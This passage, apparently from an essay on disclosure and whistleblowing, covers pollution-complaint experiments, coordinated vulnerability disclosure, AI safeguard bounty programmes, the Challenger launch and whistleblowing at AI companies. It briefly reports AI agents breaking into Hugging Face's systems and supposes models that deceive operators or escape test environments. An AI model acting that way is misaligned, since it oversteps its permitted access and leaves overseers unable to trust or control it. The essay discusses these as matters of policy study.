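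Buntaine and colleagues also tested whether complaints helped at some plants at the expense of others, since regulators might move inspectors to the plants that drew complaints. They assigned 95 per cent of plants to the complaint groups in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Plants in the control group did no worse in the cities with more complaints. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 per cent lower in those cities, though that estimate is imprecise.

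### Why the result may not carry over

Government instruments had recorded each violation of existing law, so the volunteers did not have to persuade anyone that a danger existed. A scientist who warns that a new technology may cause harm usually has to establish the facts first, and may find that no law applies.

The remedy was also unusually easy, as it was for the Brazilian mayors. Almost all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already had the equipment to meet the limits but sometimes switched it off to save energy, so a manager could comply by turning it back on.

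Above all, the public complaints worked through a regulator that could send inspectors and impose penalties. Without one, a public post may embarrass a company, but the company can wait for that to pass. The Chinese regulators also particularly feared unrest, which officials elsewhere may fear less. The volunteers had no job or working relationship with the plants to lose. An employee has to consider those losses and any legal protection available.

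So the experiment is strong evidence that publicity makes an authority act when a violation is documented and illegal and the authority can punish it. It does not show whether publicity influences a company directly, because none of the posts were addressed to the company alone.

### Investors who ask in public

A second Chinese experiment comes closer to that question. The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges run websites where any investor can ask a listed company a question, and the company has to answer in public. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2024) used these sites to ask companies about plants that had broken pollution limits, and they report the results in a preliminary draft, *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?*

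Researchers randomly assigned a tenth of 1,304 listed companies to a control group and split the rest into three equal groups. When a plant belonging to a company in one of those three groups broke a limit, the researchers asked the company to explain and correct the violation. They did nothing more for the first group, also posted about the violation on Weibo for the second, and asked companies in the third to describe their plans in their annual reports. They posted 640 questions between December 2022 and April 2023.

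The questions lowered the daily chance of a violation by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the control group, roughly half the control group's average rate. The reduction was 3.0 points with the Weibo post, 2.6 with the question alone and 1.9 with the request for disclosure. The difference between the first two is not statistically reliable, so the Weibo post may have added little to the public question.

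The paper's summary gives a different figure, 4.2 per cent, which is the drop in these plants' violation rate from 16.2 to 12.0 per cent. That figure needs care because plants in the control group improved almost as much in the first four weeks, by 5.4 points compared with 5.7 for the others. The researchers had selected every plant just after a bad spell, and bad spells tend to end by themselves. The difference appeared in the following eight weeks, when the control plants went back to breaking limits as often as before and the others kept some of their gains. Only 87 plants in the control group broke a limit, which is another reason for caution. Wong and colleagues also found no significant fall in the average concentration of pollutants, so the plants may have learned to stay under the limit without polluting much less overall.

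The companies' responses depended partly on what they were asked for. Companies that received a request for disclosure were the most likely to describe environmental plans in their next annual report, but their plants improved the least, so asking a company for a report may well produce little else. Companies that faced a Weibo post were the most likely to explain the particular violation and say how they would prevent another.

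He and Xiahou (2025), in *The Demand, Supply, and Market Responses of Corporate ESG Actions*, ran a related experiment with vaguer complaints. They sent 5,908 questions through the same websites to 2,945 companies, raising concerns about their poor ratings for environmental and social conduct or for how they were run. Many companies replied in detail, and those that received questions later published more reports and improved their ratings. More productive companies and less transparent ones responded most, so He and Xiahou concluded that the companies mainly wanted to impress investors. Reports and ratings are also weaker evidence of change than instrument readings from a chimney.

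Neither investor experiment included a private version of the question, so neither can show that public pressure on a company works better than private pressure. The experiments also did not entirely exclude regulators. After one Weibo post, a person who claimed to work for a local environmental bureau called Wong's team to ask for details.

In the United States, shareholders can put a request to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and some have used this to raise concerns about AI, with little support so far. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, counted 18 such proposals at major companies by the end of June 2026. Thirteen reached the ballot, and average support was 7.8 per cent, down from 10.4 per cent a year earlier. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in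 2024 to 7.6 per cent in 2026. Founders hold more than half the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so these totals understate support among other shareholders. Even so, a proposal from the investor group SHARE (2026) and two funds to make Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI won only 3.7 per cent. A request that Microsoft examine whether customers use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights won over 26 per cent in 2025 and returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Sponsors often expect to lose. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that investors who backed a similar request at Alphabet hoped the pressure alone would lead to a review. But a weak vote also makes it harder to bargain in private. Mishra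 thinks companies have become less willing to negotiate with the sponsors of environmental and social proposals partly because they expect those proposals to do badly.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure uses both channels in a fixed order. For years, computer security researchers argued over what to do with a newly found flaw. If they told only the maker, it might sit on the report for months while customers remained exposed. If they told everyone at once, criminals would learn of the flaw before there was any defence. The practice is a compromise, and it usually goes like this:

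1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker is hard to reach, or if many companies' products share the flaw, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on.
2. **Deadline.** The researcher says when the details will become public. The CERT center's usual period is 45 days, while Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.
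3. **Fix.** The maker confirms the flaw, writes a correction (a "patch"), tests it and sends it to users.
4. **Publication.** The researcher describes the flaw so that users know to install the patch and other engineers can learn from the mistake. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

Since 2021 Project Zero has usually waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details of a flaw that the maker fixed on time, because a patch protects only the people who have installed it.

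The deadline lets the maker avoid bad publicity by fixing the problem in time. It also means the researcher doesn't have to keep judging whether the maker is trying hard enough. Both sides know the date from the start, and extensions are exceptions that the maker has to ask for.

There is reasonable evidence that publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly software makers patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. It estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Makers also patched severe flaws faster. The study was not a randomised trial, and the flaws that people publish may differ from those they keep private. It also measured what happens after publication, which is not quite the same as the effect of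 an approaching publication deadline.

Project Zero's own figures show that makers took its deadline seriously. In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen reported that makers had fixed 93 per cent of the 376 flaws that the team sent them under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, and in 2021 only one flaw went past both the deadline and the short grace period that the team sometimes allows. But the team applied the same rule to everyone, so there is no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from better tools and more practice.

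The Chinese volunteers' threats to go to the media made no measurable difference, while most software makers met Project Zero's deadline. This must be partly because Project Zero had published on schedule many times before and had Google behind it. Software makers may take a deadline less seriously when it comes from a researcher without that record, or may respond with a letter from their lawyers.

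### Too many flaws to fix

People who set deadlines assume that the maker could fix the flaw in time if it tried. That assumption is weaker in 2026, because AI systems find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. An AI system can search a large program overnight, but somebody still has to confirm each finding, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Volunteers maintain many of the free programs that commercial products depend on, and setting a deadline does not give them more time for repairs.

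False reports also take up time. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program included in a huge number of devices. In January 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws, after his team had spent too much time on worthless reports, many written with AI.

When a maintainer receives a hundred valid reports with the same deadline, the finder has no good choice. Publishing on time gives attackers a list of unrepaired flaws, but waiting leaves users exposed, and somebody with a similar AI system may find the same flaws and tell nobody. Finders can ease the problem by checking their reports, ranking them by severity, sending them in batches and supplying a tested patch with each. This moves work from the maintainer to the finder, which seems fair when the finder is a large company with a fast AI system. The threat of publication works on a maker that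 could fix a flaw but has been putting it off, and does little when the maker is already working as fast as it can.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Many flaws in AI models are not security flaws in the usual sense. A model may give dangerous instructions when someone phrases a request a certain way, reveal private information, or treat some groups of people unfairly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued that outsiders who found such flaws often had nowhere suitable to report them and risked losing their accounts or facing legal action for looking for them.

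They proposed a standard form for reports, so that a company could reproduce a problem and judge its severity, and rules of conduct for testers. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of harms and promise not to punish researchers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass reports to every company concerned. Such a centre matters more for AI than for most software, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

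Companies have since adopted parts of this. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a general way past the safeguards that stop its models from helping with weapons. OpenAI announced a similar reward that July for defeating the biological safeguards on one of its products, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded harmful outputs and tricks for evading a model's rules, which it asked people to report through the product itself. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public programme for safety problems that fall outside ordinary security, but it also excluded general tricks for evading a model's rules.

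These programmes pay people to look for problems, which is a clear improvement on threatening them. But the companies have been more willing to accept private reports than to agree to a date after which the researcher may publish. Coordinated disclosure puts pressure on a company because the researcher can eventually publish, and a researcher whose findings are covered by a confidentiality agreement has given up that pressure. The argument for secrecy is serious when a finding could help somebody build a weapon, but much weaker when the finding is that a model treats job applicants unfairly.

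### Flaws and forecasts

Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that a researcher can demonstrate. The maker can repeat the test and see the failure, so the two sides don't have to argue for long about whether the flaw exists. They can usually agree on a fix and roughly how long it should take. When the researcher then publishes, users learn about the flaw and can see whether the maker fixed it.

A forecast about a whole technology has few of these features. Suppose a researcher believes that AI systems built five years from now will escape human control. No company can reproduce that failure today, and experts disagree about what would prevent it, so any deadline for a fix would be arbitrary. Threatening to publish would put little pressure on the company, because people have been publishing the same forecast for years. The company also couldn't remove the danger by itself, because several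 others are building the technology. Bill Joy would have had the same trouble with nanotechnology in 2000, since no single company could have made it safe.

The researcher can sometimes make part of a forecast testable. If a current model deceives its operators under specified conditions, a company can reproduce the finding, so a private report with a deadline makes sense. The company may then train the model to behave well in that particular test. This would fix the reported flaw, but the researcher's larger worry, that more capable models will deceive people in ways nobody has thought to test, could be just as justified as before.

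## What happens to warnings raised inside a company?

Employees who find a problem usually tell their employer first. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of the people who have won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting misconduct had first tried to address the problem inside their organisation. An internal warning can quickly reach someone who can fix the problem, but that person can often also decide whether anyone else reads it.

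### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, about a minute after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Utah company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so a cold ring is slower to fill the gap that opens at ignition. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that hot gas had leaked past some of the seals. AmericaSpace's *A Catastrophe of the Highest Order* (2012) describes that flight as a narrow escape.

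On 19 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the joints, tried to get a team assigned to the problem. The attempt "virtually failed", he wrote in an account published by the Online Ethics Center. On 31 July he sent a memo to Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, arguing that Thiokol had wrongly accepted that the shuttle could keep flying while engineers studied the joint. On a recent flight, the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the second. If that happened in one of the joints between the main segments, he wrote, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

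The memo led Thiokol to formally set up the team, which first met on 15 August. But Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it aloud to investigators the following February. Boisjoly had asked for a team with enough priority to fix the joint, not for a halt to flights. Five more safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster must have made the danger look smaller to anyone who had not studied the seals.

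On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers discussed the launch with NASA officials by telephone. The engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that they were inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April.

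Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued once more against launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. About half an hour after leaving the call, the managers rejoined it and recommended launching, as NASA wanted.

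Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that he and his colleagues had somehow ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but NASA's questions that night reversed the burden of proof. No shuttle had flown in such cold, and the lack of data would usually have been a reason to wait. Instead it counted against the engineers, because they could not show what would happen.

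The engineers' case looked weak because gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which suggested that the damage did not depend on temperature. But the people on the call had compared only the flights with damaged seals. When the Rogers Commission counted every flight, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol's own records therefore contained some of the proof that NASA wanted, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare and missed it. They could have got the rest only by launching a shuttle in the cold.

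The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Managers have to weigh delay and cost against risk, but they need an estimate of the risk to do so. Mason's remark about hats encouraged Lund to set aside the only estimate he had, which came from his own engineers.

The top NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still objected. They heard only that the contractor recommended flying. A warning can weaken like this without anyone lying, because each manager passes on a conclusion and leaves out the argument behind it. Boisjoly had been understood, and at Thiokol perhaps believed, but his warning never reached those officials.

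After the accident, Boisjoly gave the memo to the commission. Thiokol told Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified, and named him as one of them. But *The result would be a catastrophe* (Letters of Note, 2009) reports that colleagues shunned him and he had to leave the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation and also told the commission about the dispute. Thiokol sidelined him too, but members of Congress objected, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

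### How often companies punish insiders

Boisjoly's treatment was harsh, but it is hard to say how typical it was. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied the 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. A 2007 version credited employees with uncovering 19 per cent of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16 per cent) or the media (14 per cent). Among the employee whistleblowers who could be identified, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly (Fulcrum Inquiry, 2007).

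That figure is based on the allegations of a few dozen people at most. They had also exposed some of the largest frauds of the period, which gave their employers an unusually strong motive to retaliate. A survey of ordinary workers found a much lower rate. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which the CFA Institute summarises, 45 per cent of US workers had seen wrongdoing, and 65 per cent of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22 per cent said they suffered retaliation. Among those who kept quiet, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

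Out of 1,000 workers, about 290 reported something, and 64 of them (22 per cent) felt punished for it. About 72 others said nothing, at least partly out of fear. The 22 per cent figure probably understates the risk of retaliation, because people who expect it are less likely to speak. It also combines reports of padded expense claims with reports that could cost the company millions.

Some advisers conclude that insiders should avoid internal channels altogether. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others. They found that people who had reported internally brought over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But this does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If most people report internally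 first, they will bring most of the retaliation cases even if both routes are equally risky.

Paying people who report wrongdoing seems to help. The US government gives people who expose frauds against it a share of the money it recovers, and Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards led to more detection without more frivolous lawsuits. The approach transfers poorly to warnings about new technology, because a fraud reward can come out of the money recovered, but when an engineer prevents an accident, there is no such money and nobody can measure the loss avoided.

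### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth as shares in their employer, which gives the company leverage over them even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

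OpenAI backed down once journalists reported the terms. On 18 May, Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that he was "embarrassed" by the threat to employees' shares and that the company would change the agreement, as TechRepublic reported. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise. They won a concession worth a great deal of money because of a few days of bad publicity, at a time when the law offered little help. The concession was also easy for the company to make, since it did not have to delay or change a product.

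Whistleblowers soon made a related complaint that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators. According to a Washington Post report quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make lawful disclosures. OpenAI had not yet published that policy, so outsiders could not check the claim.

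### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signers wrote that AI carried risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and that the companies themselves had acknowledged this. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was of little use to them because it covers illegal conduct, and no law yet regulated many of the risks they feared (Stars and Stripes (2024) reported the same complaint). They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

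1. **No gagging.** The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of its risks.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation without giving their names.
3. **Open criticism.** Staff could discuss risks with those bodies and the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
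4. **No retaliation for last-resort disclosure.** The company would not punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company. An employee and a manager will often disagree about whether the other processes have failed, and a manager who heard a concern and rejected it will think they worked. The signers tried to limit this problem by accepting that people should first use a good anonymous channel where one existed.

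### What the companies have adopted

Of the leading AI companies, OpenAI has published the most extensive policy on internal warnings. It was also the first to publish one, a three-page document in October 2024, which it replaced with a 13-page version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Employees can report anonymously. They may also go to any government authority without telling the company first, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations, though OpenAI told the group that it had started rewriting the policy before seeing the recommendations.

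OpenAI's policy is weaker on safety concerns than its length suggests. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns. It also doesn't treat its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Thiokol's decision to launch could arguably have passed that check, since the managers had the authority to decide and had just heard the engineers' case.

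OpenAI has not accepted the fourth request. It treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct. The policy also gives employees no way to appeal the outcome, and AIWI notes that the company does not commit to publishing figures on how staff use the system. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether employees trust the system.

Other companies have disclosed less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said it had a policy but had not made it public. It has since published a whistleblowing policy, narrower than OpenAI's, on breaches of its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026, according to AIWI.

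In November 2026 Google faced a dispute over gagging clauses much like the one OpenAI had faced in 2024. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned from DeepMind over Google's military contracts, spoke publicly despite a contract clause forbidding her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. One of them thought the purpose was "to basically intimidate people", whether or not a court would enforce the clause (Washington Post, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

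*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that a Google executive then told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google has also removed the lifelong ban from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but employees want it removed from the old ones too. Their request is reasonable, because a later executive could withdraw an assurance far more easily than reverse a change to a signed contract. An engineer who may want to speak in 2030 can't know whether the executives in charge then will honor the assurance.

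### The firings at OpenAI

Two sets of dismissals have tested OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employer can nearly always give another reason and holds most of the records that would show whether that reason was genuine.

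Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company first said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) relays news reports that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, including some about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. After the researchers protested, the company wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

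The researchers replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. These details come from a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Koch leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so this is the researchers' side.

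No one can say who is right without knowing what the three shared and with whom. A company has good reason to keep its infrastructure details secret, since they could help a thief steal a model. A safety researcher who works with outside evaluators could also plausibly break a rule that the company had defined poorly or changed.

In their letter, the researchers also told OpenAI's safety committees that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been an integral part of their work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Employees who cannot see the evidence may well say less to evaluators, even if the company had sound reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff exactly which kinds of sharing it permits.

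### Who the law protects

An insider's protection depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law with protections specifically for insiders at the largest AI developers. The European Union relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019. In Congress, the main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

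| | Who has protection | For which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All employees for violations; only staff who handle critical safety risks for dangers that break no law | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate |
| EU directive | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law | The company or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances |
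| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in a 2026 version | Violations of law; "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security | The company or the government |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. *California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) defines it as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A warning that seven astronauts could die would fall well short of the first figure, though the loss of a shuttle would probably have met the second.

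Some people also can't be sure that the law covers them. If a catastrophic risk involves no violation of the law, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary of that group unclear. An engineer on an ordinary product team who notices something alarming may fall outside it. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators also removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

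SB 53 is stronger on procedure. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the inquiry, and report to officers and directors at least quarterly. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the quarterly reporting duty does not apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused. A quarterly reporting rule could have brought Boisjoly's memo to Thiokol's directors within three months, regardless of what his boss had stamped on it.

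European law protects a wider range of people and sometimes allows them to go public. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, they may do so if the company or an authority has failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if a report to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, from August 2026 according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

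### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only employees who report an offence. This makes the laws easier to apply, because a court can compare what the employee reported with a written rule. But legislators tend to write rules for a technology after it has hurt someone, so the people who warn earliest often have no offence to report. In the United States, the law protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but private employees mostly depend on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and told the government beforehand. They could not say whether the law as it stood in August 2026 would have protected that employee.

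The gap is narrower in some places. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as an exception among US states. Ireland treats endangering health, safety or the environment as wrongdoing that a worker may report, and British law also covers dangers to health and safety. A DeepMind engineer in London may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same work in California, at least when warning a regulator.

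Grassley's bill would apply the federal employees' standard to the AI industry. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by late August, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Even this standard would suit some warnings better than others. An employee who has watched a model escape from its test environment can describe a specific danger, while one who believes that models two generations from now will deceive their makers can describe a very large danger but not a very specific one. The argument for a strict test is that companies could not function if every technical disagreement gave an employee the right to disclose confidential material, but such a test would still leave the people with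 the longest-range warnings unprotected.

If the three researchers whom OpenAI fired did what the company alleges, no version of the bill would clearly have helped them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protected disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. But such organisations often understand an AI system better than a state attorney general's office does. For now, an employee needs the company's permission to ask one for its opinion on confidential findings.

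## What does resigning in public achieve?

Employees who resign usually remain bound by any confidentiality agreement they signed, but they no longer have a job to protect and can tell the public what seemed wrong. The explanation may matter more than the resignation, as it did for the computer scientist David Parnas in 1985.

Parnas was an authority on software design and had advised the US Navy for years. The Strategic Defense Initiative was President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon office in charge of it invited Parnas to join a panel on the computing the shield would need, at $1,000 a day. He resigned in June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. American Scientist published them that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

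Parnas's objection was technical, and he said he did not oppose military work in general. The software would have to tell missiles from decoys designed to fool it. Nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear war, and the first battle would be over before programmers could correct a mistake. Large programs become reliable only after people have used them and found the errors, so he concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust this one. Any competent programmer could check the argument without seeing secret documents.

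Parnas had a large effect on the debate but hardly any on the spending. The press covered his resignation, and he debated the project's supporters in public. The rest of the panel disagreed with him and reported in December that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts, though it criticised the contractors' existing plans. Congress raised the programme's budget from about $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion the following year. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. This was close to Parnas's view, but the government did not end the programme until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Parnas later wrote that the scientists he consulted had not disputed his conclusions, but had told him the research money would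 be good for computer science.

### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its risks. He no longer thought that general AI was decades away, and he has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hinton said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, so the company had no accusation to answer, and it went on developing its models.

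Two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI left in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, said publicly that he was confident the company would build safe AI. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and within two weeks its board set up a safety committee, with Altman as a member. But OpenAI also broke up the team the two men had led, and Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same work.

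In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter also praised the company warmly, as PC Gamer reported. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped a rule that would have made it pause development under certain conditions. It promised instead to publish risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). If Sharma hoped to prevent this, he failed, but his letter was so vague that few readers could have known what he wanted Anthropic to do.

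### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

Coxon announced the resignation on Tuesday 8 September, California time, though reports differ on the day. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday, which would be the 7th. The Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) both give Tuesday. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reproduces the posts with the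 date 9 September. X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, and the number of Coxon's first post gives 00:04 GMT on 9 September, which was just after 5 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press but told him about them in private. Coxon did suggest a remedy, though Forlini (2026) complained that he had not told people what to do about the danger. He thought that preventing a disaster might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which only governments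 could impose.

The accusation was less specific than it sounds. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to eventually lead it to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon also did not call either company's safety work fake.

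Within hours, two employees who were staying at Anthropic confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. He judged the risk from current models to be low. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

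Hubinger's "Jacob is correct" endorsed only the statement about what AI developers believe, and he did not agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Lichtenberg also counts Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but Benton had left the company about two weeks before he explained his own reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

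Neither company had an immediate comment for the Associated Press. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson added that Anthropic would support a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

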